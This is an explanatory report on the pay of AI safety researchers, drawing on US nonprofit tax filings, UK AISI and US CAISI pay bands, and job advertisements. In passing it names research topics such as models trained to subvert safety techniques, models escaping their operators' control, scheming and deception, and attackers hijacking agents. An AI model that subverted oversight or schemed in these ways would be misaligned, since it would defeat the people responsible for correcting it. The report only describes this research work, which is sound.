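# Pay data on AI safety researchers in frontier labs, nonprofits, universities and government

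## What counts as pay and who counts as a safety researcher

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes training models to do what their developers intend and testing whether they can, for instance, break into a computer network or escape their operators' control. The field is small, and its employers pay in quite different ways. Technology companies give employees shares, which charities cannot do, while universities pay by academic rank and government departments by grade. No dataset covers all these employers, so comparing pay requires combining records that tax offices, statisticians, recruiters and accountants keep for other purposes.

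### The employers

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They do safety research on their own systems, often before release. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a project to train language models to subvert the company's safety techniques and see how well they succeed.

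The nonprofits mostly study models that someone else has built. METR, a charity in Berkeley, California, measures the abilities of the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) and looks for signs that their developers might lose control of them. Donations pay for most of its work. METR accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

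At universities, professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do safety research on a wide range of topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, found research on many kinds of risk across the whole life of an AI system, not just the risk that advanced AI might threaten human survival.

Governments came to the field late. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Both test models and advise officials. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, gave its purpose as to "help advance the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", a line that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *What Is AI Safety?*

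An employer's group can change. Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles another project's money and legal affairs. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic has the same legal form, but Apollo trains no frontier models, so it now fits none of the four groups. Anyone looking for its pay figures now has to use different records.

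### Why official statistics cannot find them

US agencies classify jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification, whose current version dates from 2018 and has no code for AI safety researchers. The nearest code covers computer and information research scientists, who "conduct research into fundamental computer and information science", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021*. That includes both quantum computing theorists and people who study deception in language models. O*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, an online guide to the same occupation, lists sample job titles including "Research Scientist" and "Scientific Programmer Analyst", but none closer to safety.

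Many safety researchers would not fall under that code anyway. The official table that matches university subjects to occupations, reproduced in World of Taxonomy's *CIP 2020 11.0102 to SOC 2018*, links artificial intelligence to four codes: research scientists, software developers, data scientists and university teachers of computer science. A lab engineer and a professor who run the same experiments can therefore be counted in separate official averages, each among thousands of people who don't work on safety. University salary surveys don't separate out safety researchers either, since they typically sort staff by rank and discipline, and the discipline is computer science. Agencies will not settle the next set of occupation codes until 2027 or start using it until 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*. When they asked the public for ideas, the only possible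 new occupation they named was care workers.

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have tried to avoid relying on occupation codes. They point out that counting by occupation includes people who don't build AI and misses people who develop it in jobs with other labels. The usual alternative is to count every job advertisement that lists an AI skill, but this includes people who only use AI tools. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) instead trained a classifier on the duties described in job advertisements. They estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. CSET's earlier definition, based on occupation, gives nearly 28 million, more than fifty times as many.

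Even the narrow count is not much use for finding safety researchers. It includes a job only if the work contributes, or may contribute, directly to building an AI system, which arguably excludes a METR employee who tests other people's finished models. Safety researchers are also rare among AI developers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, puts the whole field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. If all 600 in technical work lived in the United States, a random sample of 1,000 American AI developers would contain about one of them.

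The figure of 600 is a rough estimate. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications for some 70 organisations, then settled each number by "an intuitive guess". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40 people, where the dataset had 30. Another noticed that the new version had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the present count might be 50 to 100% too low. The author attributed the revisions partly to a simpler growth model, which explains much of the change in the early years, and partly to a longer list of organisations, which supports the reader's inference. Still, doubling the total would put only two safety researchers in the sample of 1,000. Olson (2026) described an even smaller group in a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people whose job is to make AI safe might fit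 on a single transatlantic flight.

### Who is a safety researcher?

People in the field do not agree on what counts as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They observe that researchers often use the term only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The choice of definition changes whose pay goes into the average. The broad definition would probably add more people at universities, on academic salaries, than anywhere else.

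A narrower definition is easier to apply when comparing employers. Under it, a safety researcher is someone whose main work is technical research on making AI systems safe, or on testing them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Some cases are still hard to classify.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, reported that frontier labs treat safety research and implementation as distinct roles. Researchers try out new ideas, while implementers, such as engineers who build safeguards into a product, turn ideas into production systems. A change that cuts harmful output must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions, so implementation takes senior software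 engineers, whom the labs tend to find among their own staff. Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose the organisations, so the distinction is credible but we can't tell from the interviews how many people work in each role.

By that test, the job in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* is implementation, because the engineer builds systems that detect misuse and analyses reports from users. The test only narrowly excludes the job, since the engineer also tells the research teams about patterns of abuse, and the alignment advertisement lists "Safeguards Research" among its topics. Anthropic advertised the safeguards job at a base salary of $320,000 to $425,000 and the alignment job at $315,000 to $340,000, so including both in a dataset raises the top of the range by $85,000.

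The main-work rule excludes a professor with one safety project. The university pays a single salary for teaching, administration and all research. Counting in full-time equivalents might make the professor a fifth of a safety researcher, but a fifth of the salary would not be a real rate of pay for safety work. The 2025 headcount similarly leaves out lab staff who work on safety only some of the time, and acknowledges that they could add a good deal to the real total. University records seldom list what anyone studies, so their pay data cover computer scientists in general, including many whom the rule would exclude.

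Policy analysts at organisations that evaluate models are another borderline case. Apollo Research's *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)* describes independent research on scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) and loss of control, in close contact with the evaluation teams. Apollo is no longer a nonprofit, but nonprofits employ people in the same position. The job concerns safety and has "researcher" in its title, but the work is legal, institutional and strategic, so a rule that counts only technical research excludes it. METR's staff page also lists technical, operations and policy staff separately. Including non-technical staff would nearly double the field, if the estimate of 500 such staff is roughly right.

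Technical staff can also include people who are not researchers. An advertisement from METR (2026) for a cloud infrastructure engineer, under the heading "Engineering & Research", requires eight years of experience with cloud systems and lists familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" as a bonus. This engineer keeps the testing software running. Any average for METR's technical staff would mix this engineer's salary with the researchers'.

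### What counts as pay

Base salary is the fixed cash amount an employee earns in a year. A bonus is extra cash that usually depends on how the person or the company has performed. Equity is pay in the employer's shares, or in rights to receive or buy shares later. It usually vests, meaning the employee comes to own it in instalments, commonly over four years, and someone who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part. An employer pension contribution is money the employer puts into an employee's retirement savings on top of salary. According to METR's *Careers*, for example, the organisation matches staff contributions to a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, up to 8% of salary.

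Total compensation is the sum of base salary, bonus, one year's worth of equity and whichever benefits the person calculating it chooses to include, so two totals can cover different things. The value of the equity is also uncertain because it depends on the share price and date that person picks, and companies follow separate rules when they value equity in their accounts.

A lab researcher might have a base salary of $300,000, a bonus of $30,000, a pension contribution of $15,000, and a grant of shares worth $800,000 on the day of hiring, which vests evenly over four years. A job advertisement would show $300,000, and a survey of cash pay would show $330,000. A total-compensation figure would be $545,000, which adds the pension contribution and a quarter of the shares. All three figures are correct, but the last depends on the share price. If the price doubles before the first instalment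 vests, that instalment is worth $400,000 and the year's total rises to $745,000 under the same contract.

By comparison, a nonprofit researcher might earn a base salary of $250,000, with an 8% pension match and no bonus or shares. The lab researcher's base salary is 1.2 times as high, but their total compensation is about twice as high, at $545,000 against $270,000. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", a claim that does not cover bonuses or shares.

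### Averages, bands and distributions

Most sources summarize a group's pay with one number. The mean is the group's total pay divided by the number of people, and the median is the pay of the person in the middle. A few very high earners raise the mean but barely change the median. Wagedex, a site that republishes US government wage statistics, gives a median of $140,300 and a mean of $153,930 for computer and information research scientists in May 2025. The gap can be much larger in a small group. If four researchers earn $150,000, $160,000, $170,000 and $180,000 and a fifth earns $900,000, the median is $170,000 and the mean is $312,000, which is far from what any of them earns.

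A pay band is the lowest and highest pay that an employer allows for a grade or a job, whereas a distribution describes what people actually earn. For that same occupation, Wagedex gives $82,200 at the 10th percentile, meaning that a tenth of the people earn less, and $230,630 at the 90th. METR's band for the infrastructure engineer, $285,548 to $428,581, doesn't show where in that range the successful candidate would start. Analysts often take the midpoint of a band, here about $357,000, as typical pay, but this relies on a guess about where in the band people's pay falls.

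Seniority can distort any of these figures. The employers in the MATS Research interviews had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they mostly hired candidates who could work without much supervision. An organisation staffed this way will have high average pay even if it pays no more than other employers at each level of experience. A university average that includes doctoral students will be low for the same reason.

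### The sources

Pay figures for the field come from seven kinds of source. In the table, "Form 990" refers to the yearly public tax return of a US nonprofit, which lists the pay of its leaders and some highly paid staff. "Stock-based compensation expense" is the cost a company records in its accounts for the equity it gives to staff, which can differ widely from the value staff receive.

| Kind of source | Employers covered | Pay components included | Usual delay |
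|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit tax filings (Form 990) | US nonprofits | Salary, bonus, pension contributions and other benefits, for the people listed | One to two years |
| Government pay bands | AISI, CAISI and other public bodies | Base salary, sometimes with allowances; pension stated separately, if at all | Under a year |
| University salary surveys and public pay records | Universities; individual pay mostly at public ones | Base salary in surveys; often all cash pay in public records | Several months to two years |
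| Payroll records linked to research papers | Any employer in the payroll data, for people who publish | Taxable earnings, including bonuses and usually equity once taxed | Several years |
| Job advertisements and visa wage records | Labs and nonprofits, some universities and public bodies | Base salary, as a band or an offered wage | None for advertisements; months for visa records |
| Company accounts and stock-market filings | Companies that publish accounts | Total staff costs, including stock-based compensation expense, for the whole workforce | A few months to over a year |
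| Self-reported pay and press reports | Mostly labs and large technology companies | Base salary, bonus and equity, as the person or reporter values them | Days to months, though old entries can linger |

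## Nonprofit tax filings

American nonprofits above a certain size report individuals' pay and job titles to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990. The form is the best public record of what people at charities that do AI safety research were paid, rather than what job advertisements offered.

### Who appears in the return

The pay figures are in Part VII, Section A of the form. Under the IRS instructions, the organisation must first list its officers, directors and trustees, including those who are unpaid. The head of the organisation and the head of its finances count as officers whatever their titles.

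The organisation also lists its "key employees". These are people who received more than $150,000 in the year and who either have influence like an officer's, manage a part that makes up at least 10% of the organisation, or control at least 10% of its budget or staff pay. If more than 20 people qualify, it lists the 20 with the highest pay. It then lists the five best-paid of its remaining employees, as long as each received more than $100,000.

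A researcher who manages nobody will usually appear only as one of those five. If a charity paid 30 such researchers $200,000 each, its return would leave out 25 of them. The missing staff are therefore not always junior or badly paid.

### What the form counts as pay

The first of the return's three pay columns contains "reportable compensation" from the organisation itself. For an employee this is normally the wage figure on the W-2, a yearly statement that American employers prepare for their staff and the tax authorities. It includes salary and bonuses, and can include employees' own pension contributions. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Annual Reporting Requirements* (2013) gives the example of someone with $200,000 on the relevant line, of which $5,000 went into a pension, who still counts as receiving $200,000.

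The second column is for reportable compensation from related organisations, such as a parent, a subsidiary or a charity under the same control. The filer can leave out a related organisation that paid the person less than $10,000. The third column is for "other compensation", which includes the employer's pension contributions, health insurance and deferred pay. The filer must report pension contributions and health benefits of any size, but can omit most other items worth less than $10,000. When someone's total exceeds $150,000, the organisation must also complete Schedule J, which separates base salary from bonuses.

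All three columns cover a calendar year, even if the organisation's financial year ends in June. The figures are not scaled up for people who worked only part of that year. An employee who left in March still appears as a current employee if three months' pay was enough to qualify, and the amount looks like a yearly salary unless the job title mentions the departure.

### METR's return for 2024

In its return for 2024, METR reported paying 11 people. The figures below come from *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR's page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns.

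| Role | Paid by METR | Paid by related organisations | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical staff | $243,560 | $0 | $0 | $243,560 |
| Chief operating officer and treasurer | $230,384 | $0 | $630 | $231,014 |
| Technical staff | $226,183 | $0 | $4,948 | $231,131 |
| Technical staff | $215,587 | $0 | $5,048 | $220,635 |
| Chief executive / chief operating officer | $190,395 | $52,375 | $6,849 | $249,619 |
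| Technical staff | $184,335 | $84,127 | $5,993 | $274,455 |
| Chief technology officer / chief executive | $172,737 | $75,637 | $6,416 | $254,790 |
| Policy staff | $167,556 | $84,123 | $7,358 | $259,037 |
| Technical staff | $160,170 | $67,212 | $6,486 | $233,868 |
| Technical staff | $144,693 | $0 | $7,674 | $152,367 |
| Secretary and treasurer | $141,577 | $94,127 | $630 | $236,334 |

The median is $184,335 in the first column and 28% higher, at $236,334, for the totals. For the six technical staff alone, the medians are about $200,000 and $232,000. The ranking also changes, as the technical employee with the highest total is only sixth by what METR paid.

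The related payer was almost certainly the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit in California. METR began as a project inside ARC, according to the EA Forum's *METR*, and later became a separate charity. ARC's 2024 return, as summarised by Grantable, shows a payment of $94,127 to its treasurer. METR reported the same amount as related pay for its secretary and treasurer, who is the same person. Combining the two returns without checking for this overlap would count the money twice.

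METR's payroll seems to have covered only part of 2024. The charity's net assets at the end of December equalled its surplus for the year, $5,404,631, so it must have started the year with no net assets. Six of the 11 people had pay from related organizations. For four of them, it made up 30 to 33% of their reportable compensation, or roughly four months' worth. This fits a move from ARC's payroll to METR's in the spring, though a pay rise or bonus during the year would change the estimate. Some of the five people without related pay may have joined after the move, in which case their total pay also falls short of a full year's.

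The first column alone can make a pay rise look like a cut. Lucido's *Alignment Research Center* shows that ARC's return for 2023 includes three of the people in the table. One of them received $224,576 from ARC that year and a total of $248,374 in 2024, an increase of 11%. The 2024 total was made up of $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation, so counting only the METR pay would give a drop of 23%.

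METR spent about $4.1 million on wages, of which about $2.1 million went to the 11 people in the table, based on the first column. The rest went to people whose individual pay is not listed in the return. The table is therefore a good guide to what METR paid its senior staff in 2024, but a poor guide to what a new researcher earned.

### Kidd's compilation

In 2025 Ryan Kidd of MATS Research published pay figures from many nonprofit tax returns, covering 2019 to 2023. MATS was reviewing its own salaries and wanted to see what similar employers paid. Kidd scraped ProPublica's database for figures on AI safety organisations and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The most common pay level in 2023 was about $178,000.

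That figure does not describe a typical safety researcher, because the data include charities that do no AI research, as well as officers and operations managers at the ones that do. Kidd also included the nonprofit staff of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, but noted that its best-paid people probably worked for a separate company.

Kidd found that pay differed a good deal between organisations of similar size, even for equivalent roles, and gave as an example Redwood Research and FAR.AI, two nonprofits that do technical safety research. Redwood paid its chief executive $272,175 in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Lucido's *FAR AI Inc* gives $143,628 for the same job at FAR.AI, so Redwood paid 1.9 times as much. Their revenues were similar, at about $10 million and $8 million, but Redwood spent more than four times as much that year. Kidd suspected that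 the difference in pay came mostly from funding, and perhaps also from inconsistent pay policies. The gap narrowed in 2024, when FAR.AI paid its chief executive $229,331, which reduced Redwood's lead to 19%.

### Does leaving out lower-paid staff matter?

Kidd acknowledged that the data miss many people paid less than $100,000, but thought this hardly affected the yearly medians because the figures seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of pay forms a bell curve. Pay then has a single peak and a long tail of high earners, so if the peak is at $178,000, few people should earn less than $100,000.

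The arithmetic works if the curve describes all staff. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of pay, a lognormal distribution has a median of e^μ and a mode of e^(μ − σ²). If σ is 0.4, about two thirds of people earn between 67% and 149% of the median, and a mode of $178,000 implies a median of about $209,000. Only about 3% of people would then earn less than $100,000, and leaving them out would raise the median by less than 2%.

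Kidd's pay distribution covers only people who appear in the returns, and the rules require each organisation to list its best-paid staff. The distribution would therefore peak at a high figure even if most staff earned far less.

Organisations must also state in their returns how many people they employed and how many of them received more than $100,000. For 2024, FAR.AI reported 22 and six, according to the raw tax data on Siviq, a site that republishes returns. All six appear in the pay table, with a median of about $154,000 in the first column. The other 16 each received $100,000 or less, so the median for all 22 cannot be above $100,000. Leaving out the lower-paid staff therefore raises the median by more than half.

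The wage bill works out to an average of about $62,000 for each of those 16 people. Some may have been on good salaries for only a few months, since FAR.AI's spending tripled that year and it was probably hiring. The figures don't show whether the average is low because staff were junior or because they had recently joined. In either case, Kidd's claim doesn't hold for FAR.AI when pay is measured as Form 990 records it.

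It holds at Redwood in 2024, but only because hardly anyone is missing from the filing. Redwood reported pay for three people, which accounts for nearly all of its wage bill. Anyone else who worked there that year must have been paid another way, perhaps as a contractor. The effect of missing staff therefore varies by employer, so no single correction to Kidd's medians would fix it.

Redwood's return for 2023 lists five technical staff, with a median of $178,673 in the first column, but four of them left during the year, so that median mostly reflects part-year pay. If the four each left at the end of the month given in their job title and earned pay at a steady rate, the median annual rate for the five was about $338,000. That may be too high, because final payments can include severance or unused leave. Still, the one person who worked the whole year received $314,931.

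### Other safety nonprofits in 2024

In the returns for 2024, pay differs widely between employers and between researchers at the same employer. The table below compares METR with Redwood, FAR.AI, ARC and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose pay figures come from Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The amounts combine all the pay columns, but the ARC figures appear to leave out benefits. At the other organisations, benefits are mostly worth less than $12,000 a person.

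| Organisation | Top executive | Research and technical staff in the return | Their pay |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| METR | $250,000 and $255,000 (two people held the post) | 6 | $152,000 to $274,000; median $232,000 |
| Redwood Research | $283,000 | 2 | $323,000; $146,000 for a person who left in July |
| FAR.AI | $238,000 | 2 | $141,000 and $144,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $321,000 | 3 | $144,000, $153,000 and $192,000 |
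| Alignment Research Center | $328,000 | 5 | $122,000 to $239,000; median $197,000 |

At both METR and Redwood, the best-paid person was on the technical side, not the chief executive. Leaving managers out of METR's figures lowers the median total only from $236,000 to $232,000. The effect is larger at FAR.AI, where the median in the first column falls from $154,000 for all six people to $135,000 for the two researchers once the two executives and two directors are excluded. An analyst who wants researchers' pay has to sort people by job title, which is often no more specific than "technical staff".

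ARC's return lists five staff below the officers, which is the limit for employees who are not key employees, so there may have been a sixth researcher on a similar salary who is not listed. The Center for AI Safety's highest pay rose from $221,000 to $321,000 in one year, so a comparison based on its 2023 return would have been badly out of date by the end of 2024.

Some research nonprofits pay much less. The EleutherAI Institute, which studies how models work and how to align them, paid its lead researcher about $165,000 and another researcher about $104,000 in 2024, according to Lucido. These are probably among its higher salaries, because non-managers had to receive more than $100,000 to be listed in the tax filing.

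Dividing an organisation's total spending on staff by its number of employees gives a rough check on pay, because the total includes everyone on the payroll. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employed 28 people during 2024. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists $4,895,175 in salaries, benefits and payroll taxes, or about $175,000 a person. The same calculation gives about $103,000 for FAR.AI. Including taxes and benefits raises this average above actual pay, but counting someone who worked for two months as a whole employee lowers it. MIRI's average also combines researchers with communications staff, who had a large programme that year.

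Kidd left out OpenAI because he did not consider it an AI safety nonprofit and because its best-paid employees worked for its for-profit company. In 2016, when OpenAI was still entirely a nonprofit, its tax return showed what it paid leading researchers, some of whom Google also wanted to hire. One received more than $1.9 million. Another, who joined in March, received more than $800,000, over twice the highest amount in the table above. Once OpenAI's researchers moved to the company, the nonprofit's return no longer showed their pay.

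### Delay and missing employers

Form 990 pay data comes out long after the year it covers. The IRS received ARC's 2023 return on 15 November 2024, according to Cause IQ, another site that tracks nonprofits, and MIRI signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025. Publication can add to the delay. Cause IQ posted ARC's 2022 return in January 2024, when some of the pay in it was two years old.

The delay in tax filings is a serious weakness in a field where salaries change quickly. METR's 2026 advertisement for an infrastructure engineer lists a minimum salary of $285,548, more than the total for anyone in its 2024 return. Benefits may have changed too. METR's current 8% pension match would be worth up to $16,000 to someone earning $200,000, but the largest figure for other compensation in the 2024 return is $7,674, and that column should include employer pension contributions. Either METR introduced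 the match later or the people in the return made little use of it.

Some employers do not appear in tax filings under their own names because they operate under a fiscal sponsor. FAR.AI was a sponsored project for most of 2022, according to its *We are committed to transparency*, so pay from that period belongs in the return of its sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund. The sponsor has to name only its own officers, key employees and five other top earners across all its projects, so a researcher on a small project may never appear. FAR.AI now sponsors projects itself, and its 2024 return includes the director of one, who received about $156,000. An analyst could easily mistake this person for one of FAR.AI's own research managers.

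New organisations can be hard to follow for the same reason. MATS had a sponsor before it became independent, and for 2023 it filed only an electronic postcard, which MATS's *Financial Transparency* includes. The postcard, which the IRS accepts from organisations with revenue under $50,000, has no pay data. Slightly larger organisations can file a shorter Form 990 if their revenue is under $200,000 and their assets are under $500,000, according to ProPublica.

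Organisations outside the United States generally don't file Form 990, and for-profit safety organisations, which now include Apollo Research, don't either. MATS now also has a British company, whose staff would appear in the American charity's return only if they also held one of the listed positions at the charity.

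## Government pay bands

A Form 990 reports what particular people were paid, a year or two late. Government job notices are more current, but they give the pay for a post rather than what an individual received. Civil services generally set pay by grade and publish the range with each vacancy, so a notice can show the components of an institute's salaries as well as the maximum.

### AISI's five levels

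The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has five levels for technical jobs, numbered 3 to 7. The full scale appears in *Misuse Red Team*, its advertisement for researchers who attack the safeguards on frontier models to find weaknesses. Applications closed on 30 September 2026.

| Level | Salary | Civil-service base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
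|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

The salary is the sum of the base and the allowance. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the split is just civil-service terminology. Staff receive the allowance with the rest of their pay and can spend it as they like. In comparisons with other employers, both parts count as base salary.

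The allowance makes up 39% to 50% of the salary. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, which suggests that they belong to the same civil-service grade and that their pay differs only in the allowance. AISI can therefore pay a researcher far more than other officials of that grade without promoting the researcher.

Other departments also pay technical staff allowances, though smaller ones. The job board that carried the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) also listed a lead technical architect job at the Ministry of Defence, with a base salary of £59,690 and up to £15,300 extra. AISI's technical jobs are outside the government's pay framework for digital staff, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

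The last column of the table shows the employer's pension contribution, which AISI pays at 28.97% of the base only. At Level 7, the base is £74,605 of a £145,000 salary, so the contribution is £21,613, or about 15% of the full salary. Salary and pension together come to £166,613.

AISI's advertisements have contained this mistake. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, from April 2026, lists a pension contribution of £24,624 alongside a salary of £85,000. That is 28.97% of the whole salary; on the base alone, the contribution would be £12,311. A 2024 notice from what was then the AI Safety Institute gives the correct figure for a salary of £105,000: £14,771, which is 27% of the £54,710 base. The most likely explanation is that the recruitment website fills in the sentence automatically from the salary field.

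The pension is a defined benefit scheme, in which the employer promises a retirement income set by the scheme's rules. Unlike METR's 401(k) match, the employer's contribution doesn't go into a personal account, so adding it to salary is a more accurate measure of the cost of employing someone than of the value to them.

### The same salaries since 2024

The AI Security Institute's pay ranges have not changed in more than two years. In June 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised Levels 3 to 6 at £65,000 to £135,000, the same limits as in September 2026. The institute's 2025 advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, also includes Level 7, which was already at £145,000. The April 2026 advertisement lists the same ranges for Levels 4 to 6.

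Base salaries also stayed the same until sometime between April and September 2026, when AISI raised them and cut the allowances by the same amounts.

| Level | Earlier base | Base in September 2026 | Rise in base and cut in allowance | Extra pension contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £4,130 | £1,196 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £4,860 | £1,408 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £5,815 | £1,685 |
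| 6 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £5,835 | £1,690 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £5,835 | £1,690 |

The Level 3 base in the second column was still current in early 2026, when it appeared in another AISI advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. The bases probably rose because the pay scales for ordinary civil-service grades did, and AISI trimmed the allowances to keep total pay level. Staff benefited because a larger share of their unchanged total pay now counts towards a pension.

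The official consumer price index rose by 3.6% in the year to June 2025. If inflation then ran at 2 to 4% a year until September 2026, prices rose by 6 to 9% over the whole period, and AISI's unchanged salary ranges lost about 6 to 8% of their buying power. The bottom of Level 4 would have to be between £90,000 and £92,500 to match what £85,000 bought in June 2024.

The loss looks smaller when the pension is counted. In 2024 DSIT gave its average employer contribution as 27%. The higher contribution rate and higher base salary together raise salary plus pension by 2 to 3% at the bottom of Levels 3 to 6, which leaves a real fall of roughly 4 to 6%. Part of that increase may not benefit staff, because an employer's contributions to a defined benefit scheme can rise without the pensions getting any bigger.

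These comparisons describe the pay scale, not individual researchers' pay. For example, a researcher who joined at Level 4 in 2024 and moved up to Level 5 has had a rise of at least £10,000.

Totals are also safer than components for following the scale over time. Two AISI notices with the same closing date in August 2024 give different base salaries. One, for a senior research scientist, lists £54,710 for both Level 5 and Level 6. The other, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UX Engineer*, lists £55,805 for Level 5. In each notice, the total at the top or bottom of Level 5 matches every later advertisement, so the discrepancy affects only the pension sum.

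### Senior officials and other public institutes

The head of AISI is paid on a different scale. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 notice from the AI Security Institute, offers £100,000 to £162,500 for running policy, national security work and operations. The director shares the leadership with a chief research officer, who is in charge of the science. The bottom of the director's range is £45,000 below Level 7, so a principal researcher could earn more than the director.

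That range seems to reflect the grade rather than AI safety work. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* describes a post with almost the same maximum in Pay Band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the group of officials who run departments. Neither director is a safety researcher by the main-work rule, so an average for AISI should exclude its director.

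Public disclosure of British officials' pay mostly covers people at this senior level. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, publishes the appointments it exempts from open competition only at Pay Band 2 and above. Researchers on a base salary of £39,850 to £74,605 are unlikely to appear in such records, so job notices are the main public evidence of their pay.

AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national institute for data science and AI, advertised London posts in August at £45,505 to £51,465 for research associates and £57,000 to £58,482 for senior research associates. The institute is outside the civil service, and most of its work is not on AI safety. A junior AISI researcher's base salary, £39,850 at Level 3, is lower than a Turing research associate's, but with the technical allowance the AISI researcher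 earns at least £13,500 more.

More senior jobs at the Alan Turing Institute reach the lower part of AISI's pay scale. In June 2026, the Turing Institute offered £70,179 to £85,000 for a two-year post that involved security vetting. AISI's Level 4 starts at £85,000.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, has hired technology specialists as contract agents, a category of temporary EU staff. Their pay follows EU-wide scales based on grade and experience. They pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, so their gross salaries are not directly comparable with British or American ones.

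### CAISI's advertisement

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The American institute, CAISI, is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to the NIST page of that name. Its most useful pay notice predates the change and uses the old name.

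That notice, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), was open from 3 to 23 February 2026 with a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The job is to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, run machine learning experiments and help assess risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Most of this work is safety research under the narrow definition, but the job also includes tracking international competition in AI, which falls outside that definition.

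The pay range in the CAISI notice is wide because it covers two pay bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V. Most US federal office staff are on the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. NIST has its own system, with broader bands and a closer link between pay and performance. Its scientists and engineers are in the ZP career path, which runs from band I to band V.

NIST's ZP-IV posts require a year of specialised experience at GS-12 level, such as technical AI research or building software systems. ZP-V posts require a year at GS-14 level, including experience leading technical teams. A notice from CAISI's Agent Security team, which studies how attackers can hijack AI agents, advertises posts in the same two bands. NIST accepts expertise in adversarial machine learning or cybersecurity for those posts.

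The rates in each band depend on the city because federal employees receive locality pay, a percentage on top of the national rate that is meant to reflect local wages. CAISI has offices in Washington and San Francisco. For 2026, locality pay adds 33.94% in Washington, according to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), and 46.34% in San Francisco. The table shows the bands for non-supervisory staff. The San Francisco minimums are calculated from the Washington ones.

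| Band | Equivalent GS grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ZP-IV | 13–14 | $121,785–$187,093 | about $133,000–$197,200 |
| ZP-V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 | about $185,000–$197,200 |

The bottom of the advertised range is therefore the Washington minimum for ZP-IV. The San Francisco minimum for the same band is about $11,000 higher.

A second NIST notice, *Applied AI Technical Lead & Strategic Analyst (Information Technology Laboratory)* (2026), describes duties at both levels IV and V, but the salary range on a job site's copy stops at $187,093, the Washington maximum for ZP-IV. Either NIST expected to hire at the lower band or the copy left out the higher one.

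### The federal ceiling

The top figure of $197,200 is a legal limit, so it doesn't show how much NIST values the work. Section 5304 of title 5 of the US Code, the law on locality pay, caps General Schedule salaries, including locality pay, at the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. President Trump's order on 2026 pay, published on govinfo, sets the locality payments under the same section.

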